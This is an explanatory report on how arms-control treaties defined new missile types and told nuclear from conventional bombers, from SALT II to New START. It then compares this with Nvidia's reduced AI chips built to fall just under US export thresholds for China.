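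START banned any increase in the number of warheads attributed to an existing missile type. If a type was counted as carrying one warhead, its owner could not test or deploy it with two. This ban mattered most in the later argument over the RS-24.

### The SS-13 and the SS-25 under both tests

The data attached to START listed the throw-weight of the Soviet SS-13 as 600 kilograms and that of the SS-25 as 1,000 kilograms, an increase of 67 percent. According to the commentary on the database, both governments regarded the throw-weights of existing missiles as agreed, although including a figure did not normally mean that the other side accepted it.

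Under SALT II's 5 percent rule, those figures make the SS-25 a new type by a wide margin. START rounded throw-weights to the nearest 50 kilograms, but even if the SS-13 delivered 625 kilograms and the SS-25 only 975, the gap was 56 percent. The SS-13 would have had to deliver at least 952 kilograms for the SS-25 to be within 5 percent of it. The agreed figure for the SS-25 was the highest from any flight test, so a test after 1985 could have raised it. But the 67 percent gap between the agreed figures lies between the gaps of 50 and 100 percent that American newspapers reported in the mid-1980s. This is strong evidence that Washington was right about the throw-weight, whether or not it could prove this at the time.

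The SS-13 and SS-25 both have three stages and burn solid fuel, so neither of START's first two criteria is met. The increase in throw-weight is far above 21 percent, but it counts only if the first stages differ in length by at least 5 percent. Published figures, which are less reliable than the agreed throw-weights, put the SS-13's launch weight at about 51 tonnes and the SS-25's at about 45.1. By those figures, the SS-25 is nearly 12 percent lighter, which is enough to make it a new type under START as well.

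That result depends on a small difference in the SS-13's weight. If the SS-13 weighed 50 tonnes, the SS-25 was only 9.8 percent lighter and did not qualify as a new type by weight. It might then have needed the change in its first stage to qualify. If it had failed every criterion, the treaty would have treated it as an SS-13, and it would have violated the limit on that missile's throw-weight, which could grow only from 600 to 726 kilograms.

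Nobody had to make this calculation in 1991, because START listed both missiles by name as existing types. Under SALT II, a more powerful missile could count as a new type because of its throw-weight alone, which the Americans had struggled to estimate. START also required a change in a part of the missile that inspectors could measure on the ground.

### Topol-M and the RS-24

Russia first flew the Topol-M, a three-stage, solid-fuel successor to the SS-25, in December 1994. Americans call it the SS-27. Its name in START documents was the RS-12M Variant 2, which marked it as a variant of the SS-25, known in Russia as the RS-12M. Despite that name, the two governments came to treat the Topol-M as a separate type.

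The Topol-M was a close case. On published figures, it weighed about 47 tonnes at launch, roughly 4 percent more than the SS-25. Its first stage was 1.86 metres wide instead of 1.80, and this 3.3 percent difference was enough for a compulsory variant but not for a new type. The missile could therefore qualify as a new type only by the length of its first stage, which had to differ by 10 percent, or by 5 percent if throw-weight also increased.

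The Topol-M's declared throw-weight was 1,200 kilograms, only 20 percent above the SS-25's 1,000. But 1,210 kilograms, exactly 21 percent above the SS-25's figure, would also have been rounded to 1,200, so the Topol-M could have qualified by the combined route if its true throw-weight was between 1,210 and 1,225 kilograms. The negotiators had written the special rule on testing successors to the SS-25 over 11,000 kilometres for this situation, because a missile could easily have carried a few extra kilograms over a shorter distance.

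Under START, the Topol-M counted as carrying one warhead. In May 2007 Russia tested the RS-24, or Yars, from a mobile launcher at Plesetsk and said it could carry several. Russia presented the missile as a new type, but American critics said it was a Topol-M with more warheads. This reversed the positions of the 1980s, when Moscow had insisted that a missile was an existing type and Washington that it was new.

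The reason was the ban on raising a type's warhead count. If the RS-24 was a Topol-M, or a variant of one, Russia broke START as soon as it flew the missile with more than one reentry vehicle. If it was a new type, Russia could test it with several and accept a higher count. Russia had room for the higher count, since by 2009 its attributed total had fallen below 4,000 warheads, against a limit of 6,000. New missiles also stayed outside the main limits as prototypes until their owner deployed a launcher for them or had flown more than 20.

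Under START, neither extra warheads nor the bus that releases them made a missile a new type, unless the bus was powerful enough to count as a stage. Russia needed to change the missile itself. Going by the Topol-M's published figures, the RS-24 would have had to be about 4.7 tonnes heavier or lighter, have a first stage at least 9 centimetres wider or narrower, or meet one of the length tests. The combined route would have required both a throw-weight of about 1,450 kilograms and a changed first stage.

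By unofficial estimates, the RS-24 weighs around 49 tonnes, about 4 percent more than the Topol-M, and the two missiles are very similar. This favours the critics but doesn't settle the matter, because the estimates are rough and a first stage 10 percent longer could have made the missile a new type without changing its overall appearance much. The US government was better placed to judge than the public critics, because START still entitled it to unencrypted telemetry from the flights.

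Russia put the first RS-24s into service in 2010, after START had expired in December 2009. That timing did not refute the critics' charge, because START prohibited testing a missile with too many reentry vehicles as well as deploying one, and Russia had begun testing the RS-24 while the treaty was in force.

### New START's 3 percent margin

New START's protocol simplified the definition of a new type. It kept the number of stages and the type of propellant as criteria but dropped launch weight and throw-weight. A missile also counted as a new type if its length without the front section, the length of its first stage or the diameter of its first stage differed by more than 3 percent from that of every declared type. Many changes that had produced only a variant under START now produced a new type.

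Such a low margin would have made relabelling easy under START, but governments had little to gain from it under New START. The new treaty did not prohibit new types of missile, so a government had no reason to disguise one as old. It counted the warheads that missiles carried, so calling an old missile new did not change the total. The lower margin mainly meant that inspectors received separate measurements for missiles that differed only slightly. New START listed the RS-24 and the Topol-M as separate existing types, and the old question about the RS-24 no longer affected how many warheads Russia could have.

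The later disagreements were about weapons that the missile definitions did not cover. According to the Congressional Research Service, Trump administration officials told the Senate in 2019 that Russia was developing new kinds of strategic arms that would not count under New START. A percentage margin can't classify such a weapon, because it only compares one ballistic missile with another. General John Hyten, then the commander of American strategic forces, suggested that the two countries might expand the treaty to cover the new weapons.

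They extended the treaty in February 2021 without doing so. The extension was for five years, the longest the treaty allowed. When New START expired in February 2026, its definitions lapsed along with its limits. No treaty now obliges either government to tell the other that it has built a new type of missile, or to let inspectors measure it.

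## Telling nuclear bombers from conventional ones

Measurements could distinguish missile types, but they don't show whether a bomber is equipped for nuclear weapons. The same airframe can carry nuclear bombs, conventional bombs, fuel for other aircraft or equipment for hunting submarines, and the versions may look alike from above. Negotiators had to decide which aircraft counted as heavy bombers and which of those counted as nuclear.

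The phrase "functionally related observable differences" comes from SALT II, though writers sometimes credit it to START. START used the word "distinguishable", which SALT II had already used for a weaker test.

### SALT II's visible differences

SALT II named the current heavy-bomber types: the American B-52 and B-1, and the Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev, which Americans called the Bear and the Bison. According to the text reprinted by the National Academies, every aircraft of a heavy-bomber type counted unless it had functionally related observable differences showing that it could not perform a heavy bomber's mission. The other side had to be able to check these differences with its own satellites and other national technical means.

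A feature therefore had to affect what the aircraft could do and be visible from a distance. A painted stripe would fail because it has no effect on the mission, and cutting the bomb-release wiring would fail because nobody could see it from outside. Replacing the bomb-bay doors with a fixed panel would come closer to qualifying, but the bay is on the underside, where a satellite can't see it. The owner might have had to display the aircraft in some agreed way, and SALT II provided for cooperative measures of this kind.

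The treaty set the same test for aircraft equipped for cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres. These aircraft counted under a lower limit together with multiple-warhead missiles. The treaty made an exception for the current types. A B-52 or a Tupolev-95 without long-range cruise missiles stayed out of the lower limit if external differences set it apart from those that had them, even if the differences did not affect what the aircraft could do.

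Without the exception, the United States would have had trouble putting cruise missiles on only part of its B-52 fleet. To keep the other B-52s out of the lower limit, it would have had to make them visibly unable to carry the missiles. Instead, it marked the first B-52s equipped for the missiles with curved fairings where the wings met the fuselage. The fairings played no part in carrying or firing weapons. Soviet analysts could use them to identify the aircraft declared as carriers, but not to confirm that the unmarked B-52s were unable to carry the missiles. The Air Force could also have equipped more of the unmarked aircraft later.

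The Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev aircraft as tankers, which refuel other aircraft in flight. It promised to give them functionally related observable differences within six months of SALT II's entry into force. Until then, their use as tankers was not enough to show that they couldn't also serve as bombers. The treaty never entered into force, so the deadline never took effect.

### The Tu-142 and the Bear-H

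The Tu-142 was harder to classify because it looked much like the Tupolev-95 bomber, from which Soviet designers had developed it to hunt submarines. SALT II classified Tu-142s "in their current configuration", meaning the one for anti-submarine warfare, as a different type from the bomber. The Soviets did not have to make them visibly different. The two governments added that the Soviets could keep improving the aircraft for hunting submarines, and that the decision set no precedent for classifying other aircraft.

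A few years later the Soviet Union started building Bears again, this time as cruise-missile carriers. *Gains and Gaps in Strategic Forces* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1985) reported a talk in which A. Denis Clift of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that about 25 of the new Bear-H aircraft had entered service. Reviving the older bomber let the Soviet Union field its AS-15 cruise missile at least four years earlier than if it had waited for its new bomber, the Blackjack.

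Clift did not say which version of the Bear the new aircraft came from. Aviation histories generally trace it to the Tu-142 airframe, although the Soviets named it the Tu-95MS. If that is right, the Soviets built a nuclear bomber from the airframe of a submarine-hunting aircraft that SALT II had exempted.

Sharing the Tu-142's airframe did not exempt the Bear-H, because SALT II tied the exemption to the equipment for hunting submarines. A separate clause classified any type of bomber equipped for long-range cruise missiles as a heavy bomber, whatever its origin. If the Bear-H and the Tu-142 had belonged to the same type, the Americans could have argued that every Tu-142 now counted as a heavy bomber too. The Soviets kept the two separate on paper by giving the Bear-H a Tupolev-95 designation.

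START kept the exemption. The treaty listed the Tu-95 as an existing type of heavy bomber, and *Agreed Statements* excluded all Tu-142s from the class of "former heavy bombers". That class consisted of reconnaissance, tanker and jamming aircraft that were converted from heavy bombers or built on their airframes, and that carried no nuclear weapons and no other weapons for attacking surface targets.

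START was stricter about other naval aircraft. It exempted the 37 existing Bear Ds, a naval version of the Tu-95, but any further ones would count as former heavy bombers. The Soviets assured the United States in binding letters that the 37 were equipped only for maritime operations. They agreed to exhibit the aircraft as proof and accepted restrictions on where to base them, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

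For future aircraft, START made an exception for bombers configured only for maritime operations, but the exception didn't apply to any aircraft derived from a counted heavy bomber. According to the US government's commentary on the definitions, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, such derivatives were excluded even if they were built from the start for use at sea. The Soviet Union could keep using the Tu-142, but it couldn't get the same treatment for a differently named successor based on the Tu-95.

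Under START, the old Bisons also counted as former heavy bombers, except for three that carried oversized cargo for the Soviet space shuttle programme. The two governments agreed to leave those three out because that use did not fit the definition of a former heavy bomber.

### What "distinguishable" meant in START

SALT II defined future heavy bombers as types that could do a heavy bomber's job in a manner "similar or superior" to the current ones, and left the criteria to the treaty's commission. START instead counted a new type of bomber as heavy if it could fly more than 8,000 kilometres without refuelling while carrying 7,500 kilograms of weapons, or if it was equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles. Because range is hard to observe, the negotiators added a size test. A bomber whose outline, seen from directly above, covered more than 310 square metres counted as heavy unless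 its owner satisfied the other side that it met neither criterion. The negotiators chose this figure to catch new bombers about as large as the Soviet Backfire.

START treated heavy bombers as nuclear by default. Under its main text, a heavy bomber not equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as equipped for other nuclear weapons, unless it belonged to a separate category for non-nuclear, test or training aircraft. If one bomber of a type was equipped for the cruise missiles, every bomber of that type counted as equipped for them, except any that lacked the equipment and could be distinguished from the bombers that had it.

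The presumption could add many warheads to the total. Suppose the United States had 100 bombers of one type and equipped 40 of them for long-range nuclear cruise missiles. If the other 60 were not distinguishable from those 40, all 100 would count as ten warheads each, for a total of 1,000. If the 60 were distinguishable and carried other nuclear weapons, they would count as one each, and the total would be 460.

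Two groups of aircraft had to differ in function to be distinguishable because, according to the commentary, functional differences "make one item truly different from another". If the functional difference was inside the aircraft, the owner also had to provide an external difference. External differences had to be visible during inspections but did not have to be visible to satellites.

Neither side could inspect the other's aircraft under SALT II, so the treaty's main test required a single feature that both changed what an aircraft could do and was visible from outside. Under START, engineers could disable equipment inside a weapons bay and put an unrelated mark on the outside. Inspectors would examine the bay and use the mark to identify which aircraft belonged to the converted group. Between inspections, the mark was weak evidence that an aircraft was still converted, because it would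 look the same if the owner had put the equipment back.

The owner chose the distinguishing features and showed them to the other side at an exhibition. According to the commentary, the owner had an implicit obligation to make them meaningful. A government that found them insufficient could complain in the treaty's commission, but *Agreed Statements* did not give it a veto. The same document defined "not equipped" as lacking the equipment for a particular kind of weapon, as confirmed by the aircraft's distinguishing features. The term described the aircraft's equipment at the time and did not rule out a later refit.

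For the American B-1, the features were apparently not enough to reassure the Soviets. The two delegations signed further binding letters with detailed provisions to give confidence that the bomber was not equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles.

The rule could also lead START to count conventional weapons as nuclear. The conventional version of the American air-launched cruise missile looked the same from the outside as the nuclear one, and a B-52 could carry 20 of either, 12 under its wings and eight inside. A Pentagon official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *For Bombers, Does START Equal Stop?* said that if the United States reduced its nuclear total by declaring six weapons for each B-52, on paper the aircraft could carry only six of the conventional missiles too. The United States had already tried and failed to agree with the Russians on a way to tell the two missiles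 apart.

START exempted a long-range missile from its count only if it was non-nuclear, distinguishable, and of a type first tested from a heavy bomber after 1988. It treated every older long-range type as nuclear.

### Converting a bomber under START

A country could also move a bomber into a less restricted category by physically modifying it. The procedure appears in *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Conversion or Elimination of Items*, another US government commentary hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. To convert a nuclear bomber into a conventional one, the country had to modify every weapons bay equipped for nuclear weapons so that it could no longer carry them, and remove or modify the external attachment points for the weapons and their pylons.

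The work took place at a declared facility. Afterwards the owner had to move the aircraft straight to a viewing site without flying it, and the other side had 20 days to inspect it there. The bomber changed category only when the inspection was complete or, if no inspectors came, when the 20 days ran out.

No such procedure applied when a country equipped a bomber for long-range nuclear cruise missiles. That change raised the bomber's warhead count, so a country had no reason to fake it. But START did not allow the change if the same bomber had been equipped for these missiles before, even if the country was willing to accept the higher count again.

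The legal ban was important because the physical change might be reversible. The protocol specified what a converted bomber must be unable to carry, but let the owner choose how to modify it. Its rules for scrapping a bomber were much more specific. The owner had to cut off the tail at a place that was obviously not an assembly joint, separate the wings and cut the rest of the fuselage in two. Mechanics might be able to reassemble an aircraft that had been cut at a joint.

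Under an earlier treaty on shorter-range missiles, the Soviet Union had completed the agreed procedures for eliminating SS-23 launchers and then welded sections back onto some of the vehicles. START therefore required owners to cut at least 0.78 metres off the chassis of each eliminated road-mobile launcher, and prohibited reattaching the removed pieces. Converted bombers could not be cut up in this way because they still had to fly and fight with conventional weapons.

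### The ten-year rule and the limit of 75

The Soviets feared that the United States would remove its most advanced bombers, the B-2 stealth bombers, from the treaty's main limits by declaring them conventional. START therefore allowed conversion to a conventional role only for "non-modern" bombers, those of a type that had first arrived at an air base more than ten years earlier. American negotiators stated in September 1990 that a newer bomber would still count as nuclear even if a country deployed it with only conventional weapons.

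The ten years ran from the arrival of the first aircraft of the type, so even a recently built bomber could count as non-modern. The US Air Force received its first operational B-1B in mid-1985, so all B-1Bs could qualify from about mid-1995. The condition delayed what the Soviets feared but did not prevent it. The first B-2 reached its base in December 1993, so the United States could have begun converting B-2s at the end of 2003, six years before START expired.

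A numerical limit gave more lasting protection. Conventional heavy bombers did not count towards START's main limits, but each side could have no more than 75 conventional, former and training heavy bombers combined. When the two sides signed the treaty, the Soviet Union already had former heavy bombers, including its Bisons, and the United States had none, so the Soviets had less room for conventional bombers under the cap.

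The limit also restricted how much either country could gain by reversing its conversions. If the United States had converted 75 bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles, its warhead count would have fallen by 750. If it had later restored them all, they could have carried as many as 1,500 missiles, since each bomber could hold twice as many as it counted for. That would have been a serious breach, but because the number of aircraft was limited, both countries could know the worst case in advance.

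START also required countries to store nuclear weapons for bombers at least 100 kilometres from any base for conventional heavy bombers. A government that had secretly re-equipped its conventional bombers to carry nuclear weapons would still have had to bring the weapons and aircraft together, which would have given the other side another chance to notice.

START II, which the American and Russian presidents signed in January 1993, would have let each country assign up to 100 bombers to a conventional role without START's conversion procedures, provided that they had never been equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles. The country could later have returned them to a nuclear role, but could not then have made the same aircraft conventional again. The treaty still required visible differences between these bombers and nuclear ones. *Senate Executive Report 104-10* describes exhibitions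 and inspections that would have let each side see what nuclear weapons the other's bombers were equipped for. START II never entered into force, so neither government tested whether it could accept bombers that the other could openly return to a nuclear role.

### B-1Bs and B-52Hs under New START

The United States stopped using its B-1Bs for nuclear missions in the 1990s but did not convert them under START's rules, so each one still counted towards the treaty's main limits, according to the Congressional Research Service. The limit of 75 would have made it hard to convert the whole fleet, since the Air Force had planned for 100 aircraft.

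For New START, American engineers welded a metal sleeve into the rear attachment point of each set of external pylon mounts on each B-1B, so that the aircraft could not take the pylons for nuclear cruise missiles. They also removed two cable connectors from each weapons bay, which cut off the signal that prepares a nuclear weapon for arming. The United States agreed to demonstrate to Russia, once and within the first year, that the aircraft could no longer carry nuclear weapons, and it held the exhibition on time. Each converted B-1B also had a distinguishing feature, which the two governments recorded in the treaty's database.

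These changes affected the bomber's function, unlike the fairings on the B-52s in the 1980s. But a determined owner could probably cut out a sleeve and fit new connectors. How long the conversion would last depended on how hard it was to reverse and whether the other side would notice. Similarly, a chip's disabled units may not stay disabled once a buyer has the chip.

New START made conversion easier than START had. A country could modify a bomber's weapons bays and external attachments, modify its launching equipment, or invent another procedure. The country might have to demonstrate the result, but the other side had no right to reject it.

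In September 2015 the Air Force announced that it had begun converting B-52Hs so that 30 operational bombers would lose their nuclear role. As of early 2022, it had not said publicly what it had changed, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS). CRS thought the changes were probably meant to make the aircraft unable to carry or launch nuclear cruise missiles. The public could not judge from this how hard the changes would be to reverse.

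Converting the B-52Hs did little to lower the warhead total, since each bomber counted as only one warhead, but it helped the United States reach the limit of 800 launchers and bombers. The number of American launchers and bombers fell from 1,124 in early 2011 to 800 by September 2017.

The Navy contributed by taking four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its 14 Trident submarines out of the count, 56 in all. New START allowed a country to do this by removing a tube's hatch, the covering around it and any gas generator that pushes the missile out. START would have required removing the whole missile section or cutting out the tubes and the surrounding hull. New START also allowed converted tubes to stay on a submarine next to tubes that still launched nuclear missiles. The United States had to hold only one exhibition, comparing a converted tube with a working one.

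### Russia's complaint

On 5 February 2018, the day New START's limits took effect, the Russian Foreign Ministry said it could not confirm that the United States had made the converted tubes incapable of launching Trident II missiles, or the converted B-52Hs incapable of using nuclear weapons. Russia counted 56 disputed tubes and 41 disputed bombers. The bomber figure is higher than the 30 operational B-52Hs in the American announcement, probably because it includes aircraft not in operational use.

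If all 97 items still counted, the American total for the previous September would have been 897 instead of 800, well over the limit. The Russian complaint was therefore about whether the United States had met one of the treaty's central limits, although Moscow presented it as a problem of verification.

The United States replied that its procedures were sufficient. It had a strong legal argument, because New START let the owner choose the method and gave the other side no right to demand changes. Russia had accepted those terms and could have used them for its own forces.

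Moscow's concern about reversibility was still reasonable. The treaty's conversion rules required only that a bomber be unable to carry nuclear weapons, and a bomber could meet that standard and later be converted back. Russia wanted assurance that the changes were permanent. This was more than the treaty required, but it would have given Russia a better idea of the forces it might face if relations broke down.

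The treaty also guarded against the danger in another group of American submarines, the four that the United States had rebuilt to carry conventional cruise missiles. After an initial exhibition of each submarine, Russian inspectors could check whether the United States had made its tubes capable of launching ballistic missiles again. They could do so when the submarine was at a base they were visiting, up to six times over the life of the treaty and no more than twice for any one submarine. These repeat inspections would have served no purpose if conversion were permanent. They also provided evidence of a submarine's condition years after its initial exhibition.

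Restoring the disputed items could have added many warheads. At START's figure of eight warheads per Trident missile, 56 restored tubes could have added 448, and 41 B-52Hs with 20 cruise missiles each could have carried another 820. These are upper limits, since the United States would also have needed enough missiles and warheads. The work on submarines would have taken time, and Russia might have seen signs of it. But restoring old submarines and bombers would have been faster than building new ones, as the United States would have had to do if it had scrapped them.

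Russian officials said before 2021 that Washington should resolve the matter before the two countries extended New START. Russia agreed to the extension without a solution, but raised the complaint again when it suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023.

Some American politicians also thought it would be practical to reverse the bomber conversions. In 2024 members of Congress proposed that the Air Force restore the nuclear capability of the converted B-52Hs once New START had expired. The United States had stopped counting these aircraft under the treaty years earlier. The proposal does not show that the United States had broken the treaty, because a bomber that needs work before it can carry nuclear weapons is not equipped for them in the meantime.

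## Nvidia's H20 and the other reduced versions of its chips

In October 2022 the United States began to restrict exports of powerful AI chips to China. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI accelerators, responded to each new set of limits by designing reduced chips that fell just outside them. Unlike the terms of a treaty, these limits are export rules that the US government can rewrite when it dislikes the result. But they are numerical, so Nvidia's products show what a manufacturer does when a small difference in specifications decides whether it can sell a chip.

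### Slower links: the A800 and H800

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, set the first limits in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule covered a chip only if it met two thresholds. The chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to be at least 4,800. The chip also had to be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) with other chips, not counting transfers to and from its memory.

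Multiplying a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes puts different number formats on one scale. A chip can store a number in 16 bits, 8 bits or fewer, and shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 624 trillion 8-bit ones, and both give a score of 4,992.

Link speed matters because no single chip can train a large AI model in a reasonable time. Thousands of chips share the work and constantly exchange results, so slow links leave them idle until those results arrive.

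The A100's links ran at 600 GB/s, so it reached both thresholds. By November 2022 Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same arithmetic score but links of 400 GB/s. In 2023 it made a similar cut to the H100, a data-centre chip from its newer Hopper generation. The H100 scores about 15,800 and has links of 900 GB/s. Its Chinese version, the H800, kept the score, which was more than three times the threshold, but had links of 400 GB/s. An H800 also exchanges about 128 GB/s with the server's main processor, which counted towards the limit and brought the total to about 528 GB/s.

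The rule also covered chips that could be programmed to have faster links. Nvidia said in November 2022 that nobody could program the A800 to exceed the limit, but it did not explain how it had slowed the links.

Good engineers could work around much of the reduction. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers had written software that let the chips keep calculating while data moved between them.

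### The limits of October 2023

A year after its first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed the test, partly to stop Nvidia and other designers from selling chips engineered to fall just below the earlier thresholds, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules*. BIS published the new rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), on 25 October, and it took effect on 17 November. The rule dropped the threshold for links, so designers could no longer avoid the controls by slowing the links. It kept the arithmetic score, now called total processing performance (TPP), and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's logic dies, excluding memory dies.

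Manufacturers often advertise a speed twice the one that counts for TPP. A chip reaches the advertised speed only when it can skip half the numbers in a calculation because they are zero. The rule uses the speed for dense calculations, in which the chip skips nothing.

BIS added density because a limit on TPP alone would be easy to avoid. A company could divide a powerful chip into several small ones, each below the limit, and let the buyer connect them. The small chips would have the same density as the large one, so a density limit would cover them.

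For chips designed or marketed for data centres, the rule combined the two measures as follows.

| Class | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 or more, but less than 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but less than 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but less than 5.92 |

The rule covered any chip that matched at least one row. BIS created a lighter procedure for chips in the lower class, which required the exporter to notify the government in advance. Exporters had to state each chip's class on the invoice. The only limit on chips made for other purposes, such as gaming, was a TPP of 4,800.

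The A800 and H800 were now in the upper class. Nvidia replaced them with the H20, which performs 148 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368. It uses the same die design as the H100, with an area of 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or 2.91. The rule would have covered the H20 if it had the same TPP but a density of at least 3.2, or the same density but a TPP of at least 2,400. Its density is 9 percent below that limit, and its TPP is 1.3 percent below.

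Nvidia prepared two smaller chips for China at the same time. By the specifications reported then, the L20 has a TPP of 1,912 and a density of 3.14, just under the 3.2 threshold. The L2's density of 5.2 is high enough for the lower class, but its TPP of 1,544 is just under the 1,600 threshold. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) wrote that Nvidia was "perfectly straddling the line on peak performance and performance density" in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

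By 9 November, before the rule had taken effect, Nvidia reportedly already had samples of all three chips and would start mass production within a month. A new type of missile under START took engineering development and flight tests, but Nvidia had a new product about three weeks after BIS announced the new thresholds because it only had to cut down designs it was already making.

The density formula also gave Nvidia a reason to work this way, because it counts the whole area of a die, including any part that is switched off. If Nvidia had designed a new chip with exactly the H20's performance, it would have needed a die larger than 740 square millimetres to keep the density below 3.2. A smaller die would have been cheaper to make but would have needed a licence. Unused silicon therefore made a chip less likely to face restrictions, whereas START had counted some of a missile's unused throw-weight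 as extra warheads.

### The H20 compared with the H100

The table gives specifications for the large-server versions of four Hopper chips. The full die design has 144 compute units, and none of the four products uses all of them. The H20's count of 78 comes from software running on the chip.

| | H100 | H800 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die | GH100 | GH100 | GH100 | GH100 |
| Active compute units | 132 | 132 | 78 | 132 |
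| Dense 16-bit operations per second | 989 trillion | 989 trillion | 148 trillion | 989 trillion |
| Memory | 80 GB | 80 GB | 96 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3,350 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s | 4,800 GB/s |
| Link speed | 900 GB/s | 400 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s |

The H20 has 85 percent less throughput than the H100, and the disabled units explain only part of the difference. Going from 132 active units to 78 would by itself leave 59 percent of the throughput, or about 584 trillion operations per second. The H20 performs only 148 trillion, so each active unit must do AI arithmetic at about a quarter of the rate of a unit in the H100. Nvidia must therefore have restricted the active units too, although it has not explained how.

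In other respects the H20 equals or exceeds the H100. It has 20 percent more memory and reads it 19 percent faster. Its links run at 900 GB/s, the same speed as the H100's and faster than those of the H800, which Nvidia's Chinese customers could buy before the 2023 rule. BIS limited neither memory nor link speed in that rule.

This makes the H20 faster than the H100 for some work. Patel and his co-authors estimated it was over 20 percent faster at language-model inference (running a finished model to answer questions).

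Suppose, for example, that a model has 70 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and stores each in 8 bits, so they fill 70 gigabytes. The model writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time, and for each of these steps the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes from memory. This takes the H100 20.9 milliseconds and the H20 17.5, so the H100 completes about 48 steps per second and the H20 about 57. The arithmetic hardly affects the result, because a step takes about two operations per parameter and even the H20 can do them in half a millisecond.

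The H20's advantage disappears when a chip serves many people at once. The chip can read the parameters once and use them for one step in every conversation, but it has to do the arithmetic for each conversation separately. In the example, the H20 loses its lead at about 44 simultaneous conversations, and at 200 the H100 is four and a half times as fast. The calculation leaves out the data that the chip stores about each conversation. That data also takes up memory and bandwidth, which favours the H20. After loading the model, the H20 has 26 gigabytes free for this data and the H100 has 10. The H20's extra room could explain why the estimate of over 20 percent is slightly higher than the difference in bandwidth.

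Training a model is more like serving many conversations at once, because the chip processes a large amount of text each time it reads the parameters. When arithmetic limits training speed, the H20 would take 6.7 times as long as the H100.

The H200 differs from the H100 only in its memory. Each chip contains one GH100 die, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The H100 has five stacks of memory beside the die, while the H200 has six stacks of a more advanced kind. All four chips in the table therefore share a die design, although the fastest has nearly seven times the throughput of the slowest.

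IFP described the H200 as "almost 6x as powerful as the H20". The throughput figures give a ratio of 6.7, so IFP may have meant almost six times more powerful, or nearly seven times as powerful. IFP also argued that performance per dollar matters more than performance per chip, since buyers can connect many chips. If so, a cut like the H20's makes training a model in China more expensive but not impossible.

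### A small cut: the RTX 4090 D

The 2023 rule also covered Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card for personal computers, because its TPP of about 5,285 exceeded the limit of 4,800. At the end of 2023 Nvidia introduced the RTX 4090 D for China. It has 114 active compute units instead of 128, a cut of 11 percent, and a TPP of about 4,700. It has the same memory as the original card.

Raising the RTX 4090 D's clock speed by 2 percent would bring its TPP back to 4,800, the level at which BIS restricted chips. Owners of gaming cards often make larger increases themselves so that games run faster.

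The card's classification also depended on its description as a gaming product. If Nvidia had designed or marketed it for data centres, it would have been in the upper class, because its TPP was over 1,600 and its performance density, about 7.7, was over 5.92. The L20 data-centre chip uses the same die design as the RTX 4090, but Nvidia had to reduce it much further to stay below the limits for data centres. The gaming card was allowed to be more than twice as fast as the L20, and an inspector could not have explained why from the hardware alone.

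In January 2025 Nvidia reduced its next-generation chip in a different way. The RTX 5090 D has as many active units as the RTX 5090, but its advertised AI performance is 29 percent lower. Adjusted for the way Nvidia advertises speed, its TPP is about 4,750. Counting active units would have revealed the change to the RTX 4090 but not the one to the RTX 5090.

### Where a reduction sits and whether it lasts

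Nvidia has published little about how it reduces its chips, so outsiders usually have to infer the method from the specifications.

If a manufacturer disables a compute unit by blowing fuses on the die, the buyer has no ordinary way to re-enable it. But the units that Nvidia disables to satisfy an export rule are still on the die, and many of them probably work. Whether anyone could re-enable them depends on design details that manufacturers keep secret. An inspector could measure the die and confirm that it was a GH100, but could not tell from its outline how many units were active. To find out from the silicon, the inspector would have to destroy the chip, examining it under a microscope and comparing it with the manufacturer's design files.

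Limits in firmware are easier to change. The manufacturer can replace the firmware on a chip it has already sold, and owners have sometimes removed such limits themselves. After the American company AMD introduced its Radeon HD 6950 graphics card in late 2010, owners found that they could turn on disabled units in many of the early cards, which made them close to the more expensive HD 6970.

In 2021 Nvidia sold a gaming card, the RTX 3060, that was supposed to slow down when used to mine a cryptocurrency. Nvidia said a secure check involving the chip, its firmware and its driver (the software a computer uses to control the card) would keep people from removing the limit. Within weeks, Nvidia admitted that one of its own test drivers had removed the limit on some cards. In 2022 a mining-software company announced that it had completely removed the limit from a range of Nvidia cards.

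There is no well-documented public case of anyone restoring an A800, H800 or H20 to the performance of the full version. Nvidia's data-centre chips accept only firmware that carries the company's cryptographic signature, which makes unauthorised changes difficult. This helps protect an export rule because the Chinese buyer does not have Nvidia's signing key. It would be less effective under a treaty that also limited American chips, since the US government might order Nvidia to sign new firmware for chips in American data centres. The bomber conversions raised the same problem, because the country that owned the aircraft had also converted them.

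Reductions in memory or in the number of dies are the easiest for an inspector to see. The memory stacks are visible beside the main die once the cooling equipment is removed. An inspector could still miscount them, because the H100 package reportedly has a sixth piece that looks like a memory stack but stores nothing. Nvidia also considered selling China a Blackwell-generation chip, the B30A, reportedly with one large die instead of the full product's two. An inspector could easily see that difference, and the buyer could not reverse it with software.

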